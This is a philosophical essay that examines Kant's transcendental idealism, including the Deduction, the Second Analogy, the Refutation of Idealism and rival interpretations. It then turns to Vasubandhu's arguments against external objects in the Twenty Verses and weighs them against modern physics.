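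Kant's rainbow example in the *Critique of Pure Reason* shows how his distinction between appearances and things in themselves differs from the ordinary contrast between appearance and reality. He accepts that in physics we may call a rainbow in a sunny shower a mere appearance and the rain the thing in itself, since the rainbow depends on where we stand while the drops are the same from every position. But he adds that the drops are appearances too, as are their round shape and the space through which they fall. If a microscope showed us what the drops consist of, that would also be appearance. Kant even counts a magnetic matter too fine for our senses as appearance, since it would be in space.

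Kant also distinguishes appearances from illusions. We can rightly call a rose red, as long as we mean that it is red in relation to our senses. Early astronomers were under an illusion when they thought that Saturn had two handles, because Saturn has no handles in relation to anyone's senses. When planets seem to move backwards across the sky, Kant says that the senses are not at fault, since the mistake arises only when we judge that the planets really do reverse.

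Kant thought all human beings share these forms of sensibility, though he left open whether other thinking beings do. Shared forms would explain why two people both find the rose in a single three-dimensional space, but not why they both find a rose there rather than a tulip.

### The review of 1782 and Kant's distance from Berkeley

The first review of the *Critique* appeared anonymously in a Göttingen journal on 19 January 1782. Christian Garve wrote it, and the editor, Johann Feder, shortened and altered it heavily. Garve later told Kant that the published version was mainly Feder's fault. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, the historian Frederick Beiser found that nearly two thirds of the published review came from Garve's text.

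Garve and Feder described the book as a system of "higher" idealism that turns the world and ourselves into representations. They noted that Berkeley had also built on the idea that sensations are only modifications of ourselves. Kant distinguished real experience from imagination by the way concepts connect it, but they objected that dreams and visions can be orderly too. They could not see how he would tell the difference unless something in sensation itself marks what is real. They also asked why, if objects are nothing but representations that follow laws, we should not keep to ordinary language and call them objects.

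Kant was furious, and wrote in the *Prolegomena* that the reviewer seemed to miss what mattered in the investigation. He defined idealism as the claim that only thinking beings exist and that everything else we seem to perceive is a representation in them. His own view was that things exist outside us and affect our senses, although we know only the representations they produce. He called this "the very opposite" of idealism. On dreams, he replied that the same representation can occur in a dream and in waking life, and that we tell truth from dreams by whether representations fit together by rules in one experience.

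Kant's definition of idealism does not fit Berkeley well. Berkeley accepted that roses exist but denied that a rose could exist without a mind to perceive it, and Kant says something similar about appearances. Beiser suggests that Kant was thinking of *Siris*, a late work of Berkeley's, rather than the books on which modern readers base their picture of him. Kant's claim that the matter of experience comes from outside us does not distinguish him from Berkeley either, because Berkeley agreed and thought that it comes from God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing in Kant's theory rules out God as the source, since Kant says that we cannot know what things in themselves are.

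Kant still differs from Berkeley in two ways. Berkeley thought we learn about space from experience, while Kant thought we need it to have any experience of outer things. Berkeley also claimed to know that the source of our sensations is a mind, which Kant says nobody can know. This second difference matters more for the explanatory objection. Kant doesn't have to bring in a greater mind as Berkeley does, but he leaves the source of our particular sensations unknown.

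In the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant removed a passage that called bodies "a species of my representations". He also added a Refutation of Idealism, which argues that we can be aware of the order of our own states in time only if we perceive things in space. Some scholars think he had changed his mind, but he kept other passages that call outer objects mere representations and added a new one. He probably thought that readers had misunderstood his view or that he had worded it badly.

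### Rival readings of a rose

Kant is not a metaphysical idealist on any of the main readings. They disagree about the status of the objects we experience, such as a rose. On phenomenalist readings, these objects depend on the contents of our experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of phenomenalism.

Identity phenomenalism, which Feder and Garve attributed to Kant, is the view that an object in space, such as a rose, is a collection of representations. On this reading, Kant is an idealist about everything in space. But he also says that we have representations of the rose. When I look at the rose, my perception represents a flower, not itself, so the rose can't be that perception. It would have to be some further representation that exists exactly when the rose does, even when nobody is there to see it, and it is hard to say what that could be.

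Strong phenomenalism is the view that the rose exists, and has all its properties, solely in virtue of the contents of our representations. Similarly, Sherlock Holmes owes everything he is to Conan Doyle's stories, though he isn't made of sentences. This reading also makes Kant an idealist about the rose's existence. But in a 1792 letter, Kant complained that critics had taken him to mean that the object and its existence were ideal, when he had meant only that its form was.

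Qualified phenomenalists take that letter seriously. They think the rose's shape, size and position depend wholly on the contents of experience, but its existence depends on them only partly, because there must also be a thing in itself that appears as the rose. "Experience" here means the most unified and lawful account of the world that everyone's perceptions together support. The rose can therefore exist in an empty garden, because an account in which it vanished whenever people left would be less lawful. On this reading, Kant is an idealist about what the rose is like, but only partly about its existence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anja Jauernig defends a related view in a 2021 interpretation, which treats appearances as objects of our representations that are distinct from things in themselves.

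A short argument seems to support these readers. If there were no minds to experience it, the rose would not exist, but things in themselves still would, so the rose is not a thing in itself. Opponents answer that without minds the rose would merely stop appearing, and they point to passages where Kant writes of "the same objects" considered from two sides.

Allison takes this phrase as the key to the whole doctrine. For him, space is a condition that an object must meet for human beings to know it. The rose is in space when we consider it as something we can know. If we consider it more abstractly, as an object for any mind that must receive its objects through some kind of sense, we have no reason to describe it as spatial. On this reading, Kant describes two standpoints and is not an idealist about what exists.

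James Van Cleve objects that he does not become barefoot when we consider him apart from his shoes. Likewise, ignoring the rose's position in space does not make it non-spatial. Allison's defenders can reply that Kant means only that it isn't true of objects, considered in this way, that they are in space. But even someone who believes that everything must be in space could accept a claim that weak. To rule out that belief, Allison has to deny that there is any way things are apart from every standpoint, and it is not clear where Kant argues for this.

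Rae Langton objects that Allison loses Kant's sense that we are missing something. She thinks there is a way the rose is in itself, and that we can never find out what it is. The *Critique of Pure Reason* says that outer sense gives us only relations, such as places, changes of place, and the laws of those changes. Langton takes appearances to be the relational properties of substances, and things in themselves to be the same substances with their intrinsic properties, which they have regardless of anything else. We know how the rose resists a finger, but not what it is that resists. On this reading, Kant is a realist who thinks we can know only part of what exists. A realist idealist would say that the intrinsic properties are experiential, which Langton's Kant can neither confirm nor refute.

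Langton's reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's statement that space is not even a relation between things in themselves. She answers that he means only relations that follow from intrinsic properties, the way one person being taller than another follows from their heights. This makes her reading consistent with his statement, but Kant doesn't mention the restriction.

Allais also thinks that appearances and things in themselves are the same things, but she makes the relation to perceivers central. On her reading, when we see a rose, we perceive the rose itself, not a mental picture of it. Its colour belongs to the flower, but only in relation to beings who could see it, and she extends this model to shape and position. The rose also has a nature of its own, which we cannot perceive. It can be spatial in relation to us but not in itself without contradiction, much as a wine can be sweet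 to one drinker and sour to another. On this reading, Kant is an idealist about the qualities through which we know the rose, but not about its existence.

In the *Critique*, Kant warns readers not to illustrate the ideality of space with colours and tastes, which can differ from one person to the next. But in the *Prolegomena* he argues that if denying that colours belong to things in themselves doesn't make someone an idealist, saying the same of shape and place doesn't make him one either. Allais can reply that the warning concerns only how colours vary, and that the comparison holds for what people share. It is harder for her to explain what makes the hidden nature belong to this rose and not the one beside it, since we tell the two roses apart by where they are.

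## Kant on how experience becomes experience of one lawful world

Two people who share the forms of space and time could still have experiences that never add up to a world. A rose might be red at one glance and black at the next, or turn to stone overnight. Anyone who presses the explanatory objection wants to know why this doesn't happen. Kant answers that experiences as disordered as that would not be experiences of objects, and nobody could be conscious of them as their own. He calls the argument for this the Transcendental Deduction, and it runs roughly as follows:

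1. A representation is something to me only if I could be conscious of it as mine.
2. All such representations must therefore be able to belong to one self-consciousness.
3. They do not reach me already combined, so I have to combine them.
4. I can combine them into something that I recognise from one moment to the next only by following rules.
5. The most general of these rules are concepts such as substance and cause, which Kant calls the categories.
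6. I represent an object only when I combine representations by such rules, and not just as they happen to come to mind.
7. Whatever we can experience as an object therefore falls under the categories, and so under laws.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009), Kant took the word "deduction" from German lawyers, who used it for an argument that justifies a claim to property. He wanted to justify our use of concepts such as cause. David Hume had looked for a sensation of causal power, found none, and concluded that we have no right to the concept. Kant agreed that there is no such sensation, but looked for the justification in what experience requires.

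### Combining representations in one self-consciousness

Kant calls the self-consciousness in the first two steps apperception. People can have it without constantly thinking about themselves. Someone absorbed in a rose may never think "I am seeing this", but they must be able to think it, or the sight would be nothing to them. People may be unable to recognise some of their mental states as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kant can do without those states, because he needs only the premise that I am conscious of being the same subject in the different states I do recognise as mine.

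Kant calls the act of combining representations and grasping them as one "synthesis". In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he holds that combination can never come to us through the senses. He uses counting as an example in the *Analytic of Concepts*, the part of the *Critique* that contains the Deduction. A person who counts must take in each unit, keep the earlier ones in mind, and recognise that each new unit adds to the same total. They would start again every time if they lost the earlier units, and even if they kept them, they would never have a total without a concept of a number.

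Concepts of objects work in a similar way. To think of a triangle, we combine three straight lines according to a rule. The concept of a body requires us to combine extension with shape and impenetrability, so someone who sees the front of a table expects it to stop their hand. We can't step outside our representations to check them against an object, so Kant explains their having an object by the fact that we must connect them in certain ways and not as we please.

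Kant lists twelve categories and derives them from the forms of judgement. "The boat is moving" has a subject and a predicate, and this form matches the category of a substance with its properties. Judgements with "if" and "then" match the category of cause and effect. This derivation is one of the weaker parts of the Deduction. Paul Guyer argues that Kant never makes the link between the forms of judgement and the categories plausible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such criticisms have merit.

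Hume thought that association could combine perceptions without any categories. Kant replies that association varies from person to person. The same word reminds different people of different things, whereas everyone who walks around a house in normal conditions takes its front and back to exist at the same time. A follower of Hume can answer that people's experience of houses is uniform enough to give them all the same habits.

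### Cinnabar and the regularity of nature

Kant asks what makes experience uniform. He imagines that cinnabar is sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes heavy and sometimes light, and that on the longest day the countryside is covered with fruit one year and snow the next. In such a world, seeing red would never bring heavy cinnabar to mind, because the colour and the weight would not have occurred together often enough. We would never use our capacity for association or know that we had it. Hume's habits of association therefore depend on a regularity in appearances that they can't explain.

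Kant calls this regularity affinity. He argues in the *Analytic of Concepts* that if minerals were things in themselves, we could discover only from experience that they behave regularly, and their regularity would be an accident as far as we could tell. But because they are appearances, they must meet the conditions for belonging to one self-consciousness. Any that didn't would be as good as nothing to us. He admits that it sounds strange and absurd for nature to conform to our self-consciousness, but thinks it stops sounding absurd once we remember that nature, in this sense, consists of appearances.

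Perhaps Kant means that these conditions work as a filter, so that we are aware only of what we can combine. A fishing net catches only fish too big to slip through its mesh. This explains why there are no small fish in the catch, but not why there are big ones in the lake. Similarly, a filter would explain why nobody experiences chaos, but not why there is enough order for anyone to have experience, or why the order should last until tomorrow.

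Kant often writes as if the mind does more than this and makes appearances regular by combining them. That would explain their regularity better, but we don't choose our sensations. If red came with heaviness on Monday and with lightness on Tuesday, at random, it is hard to see how combining these sensations could produce cinnabar that is consistently red and heavy. On either interpretation, Kant needs sensations suited to being combined, and the Deduction does not explain why they are.

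### The house and the ship

The Deduction concerns the categories in general. Later in the *Critique*, in the Second Analogy, Kant argues that one category, cause and effect, applies to every event. He compares looking at a house with watching a ship move down a river.

We see the parts of the house one after another, perhaps from roof to basement, and we see the ship in one position after another as it moves downstream. Yet we judge that the parts of the house exist at the same time, while the ship occupies its positions at different times. Our perceptions come one after another in both cases, so their succession can't account for this difference. We can't determine the order by perceiving time itself either, because we never perceive time apart from the things in it.

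Kant points out that we can look at a house from the bottom up or from right to left, but when we watch a ship move downstream, we could not have seen it downstream first. To think of this order as belonging to the ship and not just to our looking, we have to think that its later position always follows, by a rule, from some condition in the earlier state of things. That condition can be the current and need not be the ship's earlier position. Kant concludes that we can experience an event only if it has a cause.

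His argument does not support a conclusion this strong. Suppose a ship lurched upstream without a cause. Someone on the bank would still see it at the lower point before the higher one, and could not have seen these positions in the opposite order. Kant can reply that the observer cannot justifiably call the order fixed without already thinking of a rule. But the observer could rely on rules about everything else in the scene, such as that the banks stay still and a watch runs steadily. Similarly, physicists record when a radioactive atom decays, although standard quantum mechanics contains no condition that determines the moment.

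Kant has shown that we need a great deal of causal regularity to tell an event from an unchanging arrangement, but not that every event has a cause. The first, weaker conclusion is still useful to him, because the explanatory objection is about large-scale order.

### The Refutation of Idealism

The Second Analogy takes it for granted that we perceive things like ships and houses. In the Refutation of Idealism, Kant tries to prove this against Descartes, who treated his own existence as certain and the existence of bodies as open to doubt. George Dicker reconstructs the argument in six steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

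1. I am aware that I have had experiences in a specific order in time.
2. I can be aware of this only if I perceive something permanent by which I can determine their order.
3. None of my own conscious states can be this permanent thing.
4. Time itself can't be it either.
5. If steps 2 to 4 are true, I can be aware of the order of my experiences only if I perceive lasting objects in space outside me.
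6. I therefore perceive lasting objects in space outside me.

Someone may remember eating breakfast and taking a phone call, but neither memory shows when the event happened. They can work out which came first if they recall that the sun was low during breakfast and high during the call. Nothing in their inner life changes as regularly as the sun's position. Very short stretches of time can be exceptions, since, as Jonathan Bennett notes, we can remember hearing "mad" and not "dam" without consulting a clock. Dicker therefore limits the argument to the many experiences whose order we can't simply remember.

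The main objection is that we could also date our experiences by Berkeley's sun. For Berkeley, the sun consists of ideas, but those ideas move across the sky as regularly as Kant's sun does, so anyone could use them to work out when they had breakfast. Even brief mental flashes, one every second, each showing the date and time, would be enough. So the argument doesn't show that we need objects any more independent of perception than Berkeley's.

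Defenders can answer that Kant's objects differ importantly from Berkeley's. When an oar looks bent in water, Berkeley thinks that what we immediately see really is bent, and that we go wrong only if we infer that it will feel bent too. For Kant, the oar is straight even while it looks bent, because a bent oar would not fit the causal laws that connect all our perceptions. This difference is real, but the Refutation gives no reason to prefer Kant's account to Berkeley's.

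A sceptic can also reject the first step. Bertrand Russell suggested that, for all I know, I came into existence five minutes ago with all my memories, in which case I never ate the breakfast whose time I am trying to work out. In 1968, Barry Stroud raised a more general objection to such arguments, that believing in outer objects would serve the same purpose as their actual existence. The Refutation should trouble a solipsist who trusts their memory, but someone who also doubts memory can reject it.

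### Things that nobody perceives

Kant uses causal laws to decide what is real, so he can also say what happens in an empty room. In the *Critique*, he allows that the moon may have inhabitants although nobody has ever perceived them, meaning that we might meet them if our experience went far enough. A thing in space is real if the laws of experience connect it with something that someone perceives. For example, we perceive iron filings moving towards a magnet, and Kant thinks we can infer a magnetic matter that we would perceive if our senses were finer. Physicists have since given up this magnetic matter, so such inferences can fail, but Kant's account of how we learn about things we can't see is still recognisable.

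Kant treats the past the same way. Events before I was born are real because a chain of causes leads back to them from what I perceive now. Russell's cat is an easy case for this theory. The laws that connect a fed cat with a hungry one require the cat to have been in some state at every moment in between, so a cat that comes back hungry must have gone on using up its last meal while it was out of sight. Of the four facts that the explanatory objection appeals to, Kant explains the persistence of unperceived things best.

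This sounds like Mill's phenomenalism, and Kant could borrow Pelczar's reply that the many conditionals follow from a smaller group. But Kant thinks possible experiences rest on something further, which determines what we meet with as our experience advances and how far we can go. It lies outside space and time, so we can't know what it is. He calls it the transcendental object and allows us to attribute to it the whole extent and connection of our possible perceptions. He therefore avoids Chalmers's complaint that the phenomenalist's conditionals match one another for no reason, though he can't say what explains the match.

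### Judgements that claim to hold for everyone

In the *Prolegomena*, Kant separates judgements of perception from judgements of experience. A judgement of perception connects sensations only in the mind of the person who has them, while a judgement of experience is meant to hold for everyone and at all times. His first examples of judgements of perception are "the room is warm" and "the sugar is sweet", though he admits in a footnote that these concern only feeling and could never become judgements of experience.

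Kant's example of a judgement about one's own perceptions that can become a judgement about an object is that air is elastic. Suppose someone squeezes a bag of air and feels it push back. They can connect the squeezing and the push simply as two things they happened to feel. To claim that air is elastic, they must apply the concept of cause to the two perceptions and hold that anyone in the same circumstances would have to connect them in the same way.

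Kant then argues that saying a judgement holds for everyone is equivalent to saying it is true of an object. If several judgements agree with one object, they must agree with one another. And if I claim that everyone must agree with my judgement, the only reason I could give is that we are all judging the same object.

This is a good account of what we claim when we say that air is elastic, but it doesn't explain why the claim succeeds. Two people could both apply the concept of cause correctly and still disagree about air if their sensations didn't match.

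### Why the "I think" does not reveal a mind that makes the world

If each of us combines our representations into a world, Kant may seem to have turned every person into the mind that the explanatory objection asks for. In the Paralogisms, a chapter about faulty arguments concerning the soul, Kant, in the *Critique*, denies that we have any knowledge of such a mind. The first of these arguments runs as follows:

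1. Whatever we must always think of as a subject, and never as a property of something else, is a substance.
2. I must always think of myself as the subject of my thoughts, and never as a property of something else.
3. I am therefore a substance.

Kant accepts the conclusion if "substance" means only the subject of a judgement. But people who use this argument want to conclude that the soul lasts, perhaps even after death. To show this, they would need to perceive something in themselves that stays the same while their thoughts come and go, and nobody perceives this. The "I" accompanies every thought, but it has no features by which we could pick out a lasting thing. Kant says that this "I or he or it (the thing) which thinks" is just an X that we know only through its thoughts.

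Another of these arguments is meant to prove that the soul has no parts. If a different being thought each word of a verse, no being would think the whole verse, so it seems a thought must belong to a single simple thing. Kant answers that many things acting together might produce a thought, as the parts of a body together produce its motion. The word "I" is simple because it doesn't describe what it stands for, and a simple word can stand for something complicated.

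Kant also considers whether the same substance does a person's thinking from one moment to the next. One elastic ball can pass its whole motion to another, and he imagines a series of substances that pass on all their thoughts and memories in this way. The last would remember all those thoughts as its own, even though it wasn't there from the start. So a person's sense of having been one subject all along doesn't prove that a single substance lasted throughout.

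The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* includes among Kant's main theses the claim that consciousness of oneself is not knowledge of oneself. The self I can know, with its moods and memories, is an appearance in time. It falls under the same laws as the rose, so it can't have produced those laws.

Critics can object that synthesis is an act, so something must perform it. Kant would agree, but this supports the explanatory objection less than it seems to. The objector ruled out human minds because they lack the knowledge and control to order a world, but synthesis requires neither. We combine the sounds of our own language into sentences without deciding to or knowing how, and Kant describes synthesis as the work of imagination, a blind power of which we are rarely conscious. The objection is stronger when applied to time. If synthesis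 gives experience its order in time, it is hard to understand how synthesis could itself change over time, and Kant's account of the unknown subject does not explain this.

### General law and particular laws

Kant's argument is meant to show that something must cause water to turn to ice. It does not show that the cause is cold, or that water freezes at 0°C rather than 30°C. Kant accepts this limit. He says that we can know a priori the laws that make nature possible, but that we have to discover all particular laws through experience.

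Nature could satisfy the general law that every change has a cause and still be too complex for us to predict. Suppose the colour of cinnabar depended on the positions of ten thousand stars, according to a rule too complicated for anyone to find. Seeing red would then no more bring heavy cinnabar to mind than if the colour changed by chance. When people put water in the freezer and expect ice in the morning, they rely on nature having laws simple enough to learn, which the categories do not guarantee.

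Kant took up the problem in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He argued that anyone who investigates nature has to assume that its particular laws form a system we can understand, as if an understanding other than ours had arranged them for our benefit. This assumption, he added, guides our research but doesn't entitle us to claim that such an understanding exists. His position is very close to the explanatory objection. He agrees that the order in particular laws looks like the work of a greater mind, but he refuses to draw that conclusion and has no other explanation. Physicalists can't explain their deepest laws either, but they don't hold that nature gets its lawfulness from us, so they have less reason to be embarrassed by laws we can't supply.

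### Jacobi's objection

Kant holds that things resist our will because we receive sensations rather than make them. On this view, Schwitzgebel could not draw the queen of clubs by willing it because how a card looks depends on what affects his senses. The German philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi argued in 1787 that Kant had no right to this explanation.

Jacobi thought that the source of our sensations must be a thing in itself. It can't be an appearance, because appearances depend on the representations that this source has to produce. But to affect something is to act as a cause, and Kant says that we can know causes only among appearances. Jacobi complained that he had to assume things that affect us to get into Kant's system, but could not stay in it while holding that assumption.

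Kant's defenders usually reply that he forbids knowledge of things in themselves but not thoughts about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he allows us to use the categories to think about things we can't know. We can then think of a thing in itself as the ground of our sensations, only in the sense that an "if" clause gives the ground for a "then" clause, without supposing that it acts at a time or according to a law of physics. Kant says that we speak of an unknown cause only to have something that corresponds to our capacity to receive sensations.

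This removes the contradiction, but Kant asserts that things in themselves affect us, rather than merely entertaining the thought. His evidence is that our sensations don't depend on our will. But dreams don't depend on our will either, and we don't trace them to something outside us. When he discusses Descartes, Kant mentions that the cause of our representations of outer things might lie in ourselves. Since he holds that we don't know what we are in ourselves, he can't rule out that the hidden subject produces its own sensations.

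Langton and Allais can answer Jacobi's objection more easily, because on their readings the rose we see and the rose as it is in itself are one thing. The rose affects our eyes, and only its inner nature remains unknown. They can then accept the ordinary account of light and retinas, though they must also say that the rose has the power to affect us whether or not anyone experiences it. The objection is much more damaging to readings on which the rose depends entirely on our representations for its existence.

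### Whether other people share the same forms

Agreement between observers is the hardest of the four facts for Kant to explain. He assumes that all human beings have the same forms of intuition and the same categories. In the Paralogisms, he explains why we assume that other people's self-consciousness is like our own. We never perceive another person's thinking, so we can represent them as a thinking being only by putting ourselves in their place. But this is no evidence that other people think as we do.

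Kant could add that the assumption is not an ordinary guess. He says that we can't conceive of any forms of intuition other than space and time, or of any understanding that works without concepts. If someone had other forms, we could not experience the same rose as them, or even disagree with them about where it was. People do point at things, give directions and arrive at the same gate, which is good evidence that their forms are at least very similar.

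Two people could share the categories, space and time, and one could still find a rose where the other finds a tulip, each in an orderly experience where everything has a cause. In the Deduction, Kant argues that all of my representations must be able to belong to my self-consciousness, and all of yours to yours. The *Analytic of Concepts* asserts that there is only one experience, just as there is only one space, but Kant's argument for this connects perceptions within a single self-consciousness, not between people.

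Kant therefore needs the unknown source of our sensations to affect different people in matching ways. If it does, they can predict each other's view of a table just as a physicalist would. This makes Kant better off than a phenomenalist who takes every possible view as a separate basic fact. But he has no account of why the source gives two people matching sensations, and if he is right about the limits of knowledge, nobody could provide one.

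## Vasubandhu's arguments against external objects

Vasubandhu denied that our sensations come from anything outside minds, whereas Kant traced them to a source that we can never know. Vasubandhu argued for his view in the *Twenty Verses*, a short poem with his own prose commentary, in which he debates mostly with other Buddhists. Silk (2016) translates both the verses and the commentary in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu’s Viṁśikā (I)*.

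Vasubandhu claims that everything in the three realms is mere representation. Buddhists believe that living beings can be reborn into any of these realms, which for nearly everyone make up the whole universe. He explains that "mere" excludes external objects, but not the feelings and other mental states that accompany cognition. He compares us to people with an eye disease who see a second moon or hairs that aren't there.

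The comparison does not prove the thesis, because a few experiences without objects don't show that all experiences lack them. Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, read the opening as a statement of Vasubandhu's thesis and a first reason to take it seriously.

### The opponent's four objections

The opponent replies that ordinary experience has four features that mere representations lack:

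- Place. We see a village in one place and not everywhere.
- Time. We see it there at some times and not always.
- Sharing. Everyone who is present sees the village, while only the person with the eye disease sees the hairs.
- Effects. Food relieves hunger, but food in a dream does not, and nobody can live in a mirage of a city.

These objections overlap with the explanatory objection, which also appeals to regularity and agreement between observers. But here the opponent claims that experience could not have these features without external objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu*, this stronger claim makes Vasubandhu's task easier, because he needs only one counterexample to each objection.

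### Dreams, hungry ghosts and the guardians of hell

Vasubandhu uses dreams as a counterexample to the claim that only external objects can explain why experiences occur at particular places and times. A dreamer sees a garden or a village in a particular place and at a particular moment, although neither is there. *Buddhist Idealism* (Finnigan 2017) gives the example of a blue wren in a dream. The blue stays on the bird's feathers as it flits about and doesn't spread over everything else.

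Vasubandhu uses the example of hungry ghosts to argue that several beings can see the same thing even when it isn't there. In Buddhist belief, these ghosts suffer constant hunger and thirst because of what they did in earlier lives. Where there should be water, they all see a river of pus, urine and excrement, guarded by men with staffs and swords. Even if the ghosts are misperceiving a real river, that river contains no pus, so something other than real pus must explain why they all see it.

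Vasubandhu's example of an unreal thing having an effect is a wet dream, in which a man ejaculates without a partner. Finnigan points out that both sides can easily beg the question. If the opponent means that drinking lowers the level of water in an external glass, they have assumed that there is an external glass. If Vasubandhu means that the dream produces physical semen, he has also assumed something physical. The objection is fairer if it concerns only a sequence of experiences, such as seeing water, drinking it, seeing less of it and feeling less thirsty. Such a sequence can also occur in a dream. But dream food doesn't feed the sleeper, so the wet dream shows only that some unreal things have some effects.

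The opponent could also grant each example and deny that anything merely mental has all four features at once. Vasubandhu answers with the Buddhist hells. Everyone reborn in a hell sees the same guardians, dogs, crows and moving iron mountains, at particular places and times, and the guardians cause them pain. Yet he thinks the guardians can't be real beings, for several reasons:

- They don't suffer as the other beings in hell do.
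- If guardians and victims tortured one another, nothing would make one group the guardians.
- Victims who were as large and strong as their torturers would not be so afraid of them.
- Anyone who couldn't bear the burning iron ground would be in no state to torture others on it.
- Beings whose past acts did not condemn them to hell would not be born there.

The opponent replies that animals can be born in heaven, so perhaps animals or ghosts can be born in hell as guardians. Vasubandhu answers that animals in heaven enjoy pleasures they earned through their past acts, whereas the guardians do not suffer the pain of hell.

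The opponent then suggests that the guardians are lifeless matter, which the victims' past acts produce and move. Vasubandhu asks why matter is needed. Both sides believe in karma, that people's acts bring them good or bad results later. They also agree that an act leaves a trace in the person's mind-stream, the causal series of momentary mental events that makes up one being without a lasting self. Vasubandhu argues that it is simpler to suppose the result also occurs in the mind-stream than to suppose it appears elsewhere as matter.

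This is a strong reply to Vasubandhu's opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buddhists commonly believed that karma shapes the places where beings live as well as their rebirths. His opponents would therefore have to answer the same question about an ordinary mudslide that destroys one house and spares the next.

Readers who don't believe in karma or the hells still lack an example with all four features. A shared video game comes close, but it depends on a computer outside the players' minds, so it doesn't show that shared experiences can occur without any external cause.

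### The appeal to scripture

The opponent next appeals to the Buddha, who taught that there are eyes and visible forms, ears and sounds, and so on for the other senses. Vasubandhu replies that the Buddha adapted his teaching to his listeners. For example, the Buddha spoke of beings who are born spontaneously, but he also taught that there are no lasting beings, only passing events and their causes. Vasubandhu concludes that the Buddha must have meant only that a mind-stream continues after death.

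Vasubandhu interprets the Buddha's teaching about the senses in the same way. In his reading, the Buddha used "eye" to mean a seed, a trace in the mind-stream that later ripens into a visual experience, and "visible form" to mean what appears in that experience. The teaching helped people see that perception doesn't require a self who perceives.

The opponent objects that if nothing exists, mere representation doesn't exist either. Vasubandhu answers that he denies only the nature people imagine things to have, in which they are divided into subject and object, and not the nature that buddhas know and words cannot express.

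This way of reading scripture is reasonable only if Vasubandhu has grounds to think the Buddha did not mean his words literally. He therefore tries to show that external objects of perception are impossible.

### The argument against matter

The argument assumes that an atom is the smallest piece of matter and has no parts. It runs as follows:

1. An external object of sight would have to be a single whole, many separate atoms, or a cluster of atoms.
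2. It is not a single whole over and above its parts, because nobody perceives such a whole apart from the parts.
3. It is not many separate atoms, because nobody perceives atoms one by one.
4. To form a cluster, atoms must join. An atom in the middle would join six others, one on each of its four sides, one above and one below.
5. If the six touch it in different places, it has six parts and is not an atom.
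6. If they all occupy the same place as it does, the seven take up no more room than one. However many atoms there were, the cluster would be the size of a single atom, and nobody could see it.
7. It is therefore not a cluster of atoms either, so there is no external object of sight.

The Vaibhashikas of Kashmir, a Buddhist school whose system Vasubandhu had studied, held that atoms never touch because they have no parts, but that clusters of atoms do touch. Vasubandhu objects that a cluster is nothing besides its atoms, so if atoms cannot touch, clusters cannot either.

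Vasubandhu then argues that atoms are impossible whether or not they touch. When the sun rises, one side of a thing is bright and the other is in shadow, but an atom without sides could not be shaded on one side. It would also have no surface to stop another atom from entering its place. The opponent says that shadow and resistance belong to the cluster of atoms, not to the single atom. Vasubandhu replies that they can't belong to the cluster unless it is something other than the atoms.

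This reply is weak because twenty people can surround a house although none of them can do it alone, and the group is not an extra person. Many atoms might likewise block light together even if no single atom can. Vasubandhu could answer that people can surround a house only because each of them has a left and a right side, whereas atoms without sides could never close the gaps between them. But that answer works only if things must fill a path to block it.

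The opponent suggests that they forget about atoms and say that the external object is simply something blue. Vasubandhu asks whether the blue thing is one or many. If it is one undivided thing, he thinks four absurd results follow:

- A person could cross the whole of it in a single step.
- Nobody could see the near side without also seeing the far side.
- Elephants and horses standing on it could not be in separate places with gaps between them.
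- Tiny creatures in water would be as easy to see as large ones of the same form.

We therefore have to divide it into parts, and he thinks this leads back to atoms.

### Vasubandhu's atoms and modern physics

Modern physicists do not use atoms of this kind. Their atoms have a nucleus and usually several electrons, so showing that an atom has parts is no objection to their theory. Vasubandhu could ask the same questions about electrons, which have no known parts, but electrons don't form solid things by touching. They repel one another at a distance, and a rule of quantum mechanics, the Pauli exclusion principle, prevents any two of them from being in the same state. These two facts explain most of why a hand doesn't pass through a table, and neither requires an electron to have a surface. The Vaibhashikas were closer to the modern view when they said that atoms never touch.

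Vasubandhu was right that a single atom has no dark side, but wrong to conclude that a cluster of atoms could not cast a shadow. The wavelength of green light is about 5,000 times the width of a hydrogen atom, so light does not illuminate one half of the atom and leave the other half dark. But atoms absorb and scatter light, so enough of them together cast a shadow.

Vasubandhu could also ask whether a quantum field is one thing or many. Physicists treat an electron as a disturbance in such a field, which extends through all of space. Because the field's values differ from place to place, he would say that it can't be one thing. But a thing may have different regions without consisting of separate pieces. He and his Buddhist opponents agreed that whatever has parts is real only if its ultimate parts are real. Physicists don't have to accept this, and they can leave open whether matter has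 any ultimate parts.

The same reasoning raises a problem for representations. A patch of blue in someone's visual experience has a left half and a right half. If nothing with two halves can be one thing, the experience is as problematic as the external object. Vasubandhu can reply that the patch only seems extended, just as an elephant in a dream only seems to take up room. But he would then have to explain how an experience without parts can seem to have halves.

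The argument is therefore effective against the view that partless atoms form larger things by touching, but it does not show that matter as physicists now describe it is impossible.

### Perception, butchers and other minds

The opponent next appeals to perception, which they regard as the best evidence there is, and asks how someone can be aware of perceiving an external object if there are none. Vasubandhu answers that dreamers have the same awareness. He adds that the thought "I am perceiving this" comes only after the visual experience it refers to has ended. If things last only a moment, as many Buddhists believed, the object would be gone by then too.

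The opponent says that we can remember only what we have experienced, so we must once have seen external objects. Vasubandhu replies that a memory of a tree requires only an earlier experience in which a tree appeared.

Vasubandhu's opponent objects that if waking life were like a dream, everyone would know that its objects are unreal. Vasubandhu answers that dreamers don't know this until they wake up, and that we have not yet woken up in the way that Buddhist insight makes possible. This answer explains how our confidence in external objects could be mistaken, but it isn't evidence of a mistake, because most of us have had no such awakening to compare with ordinary life.

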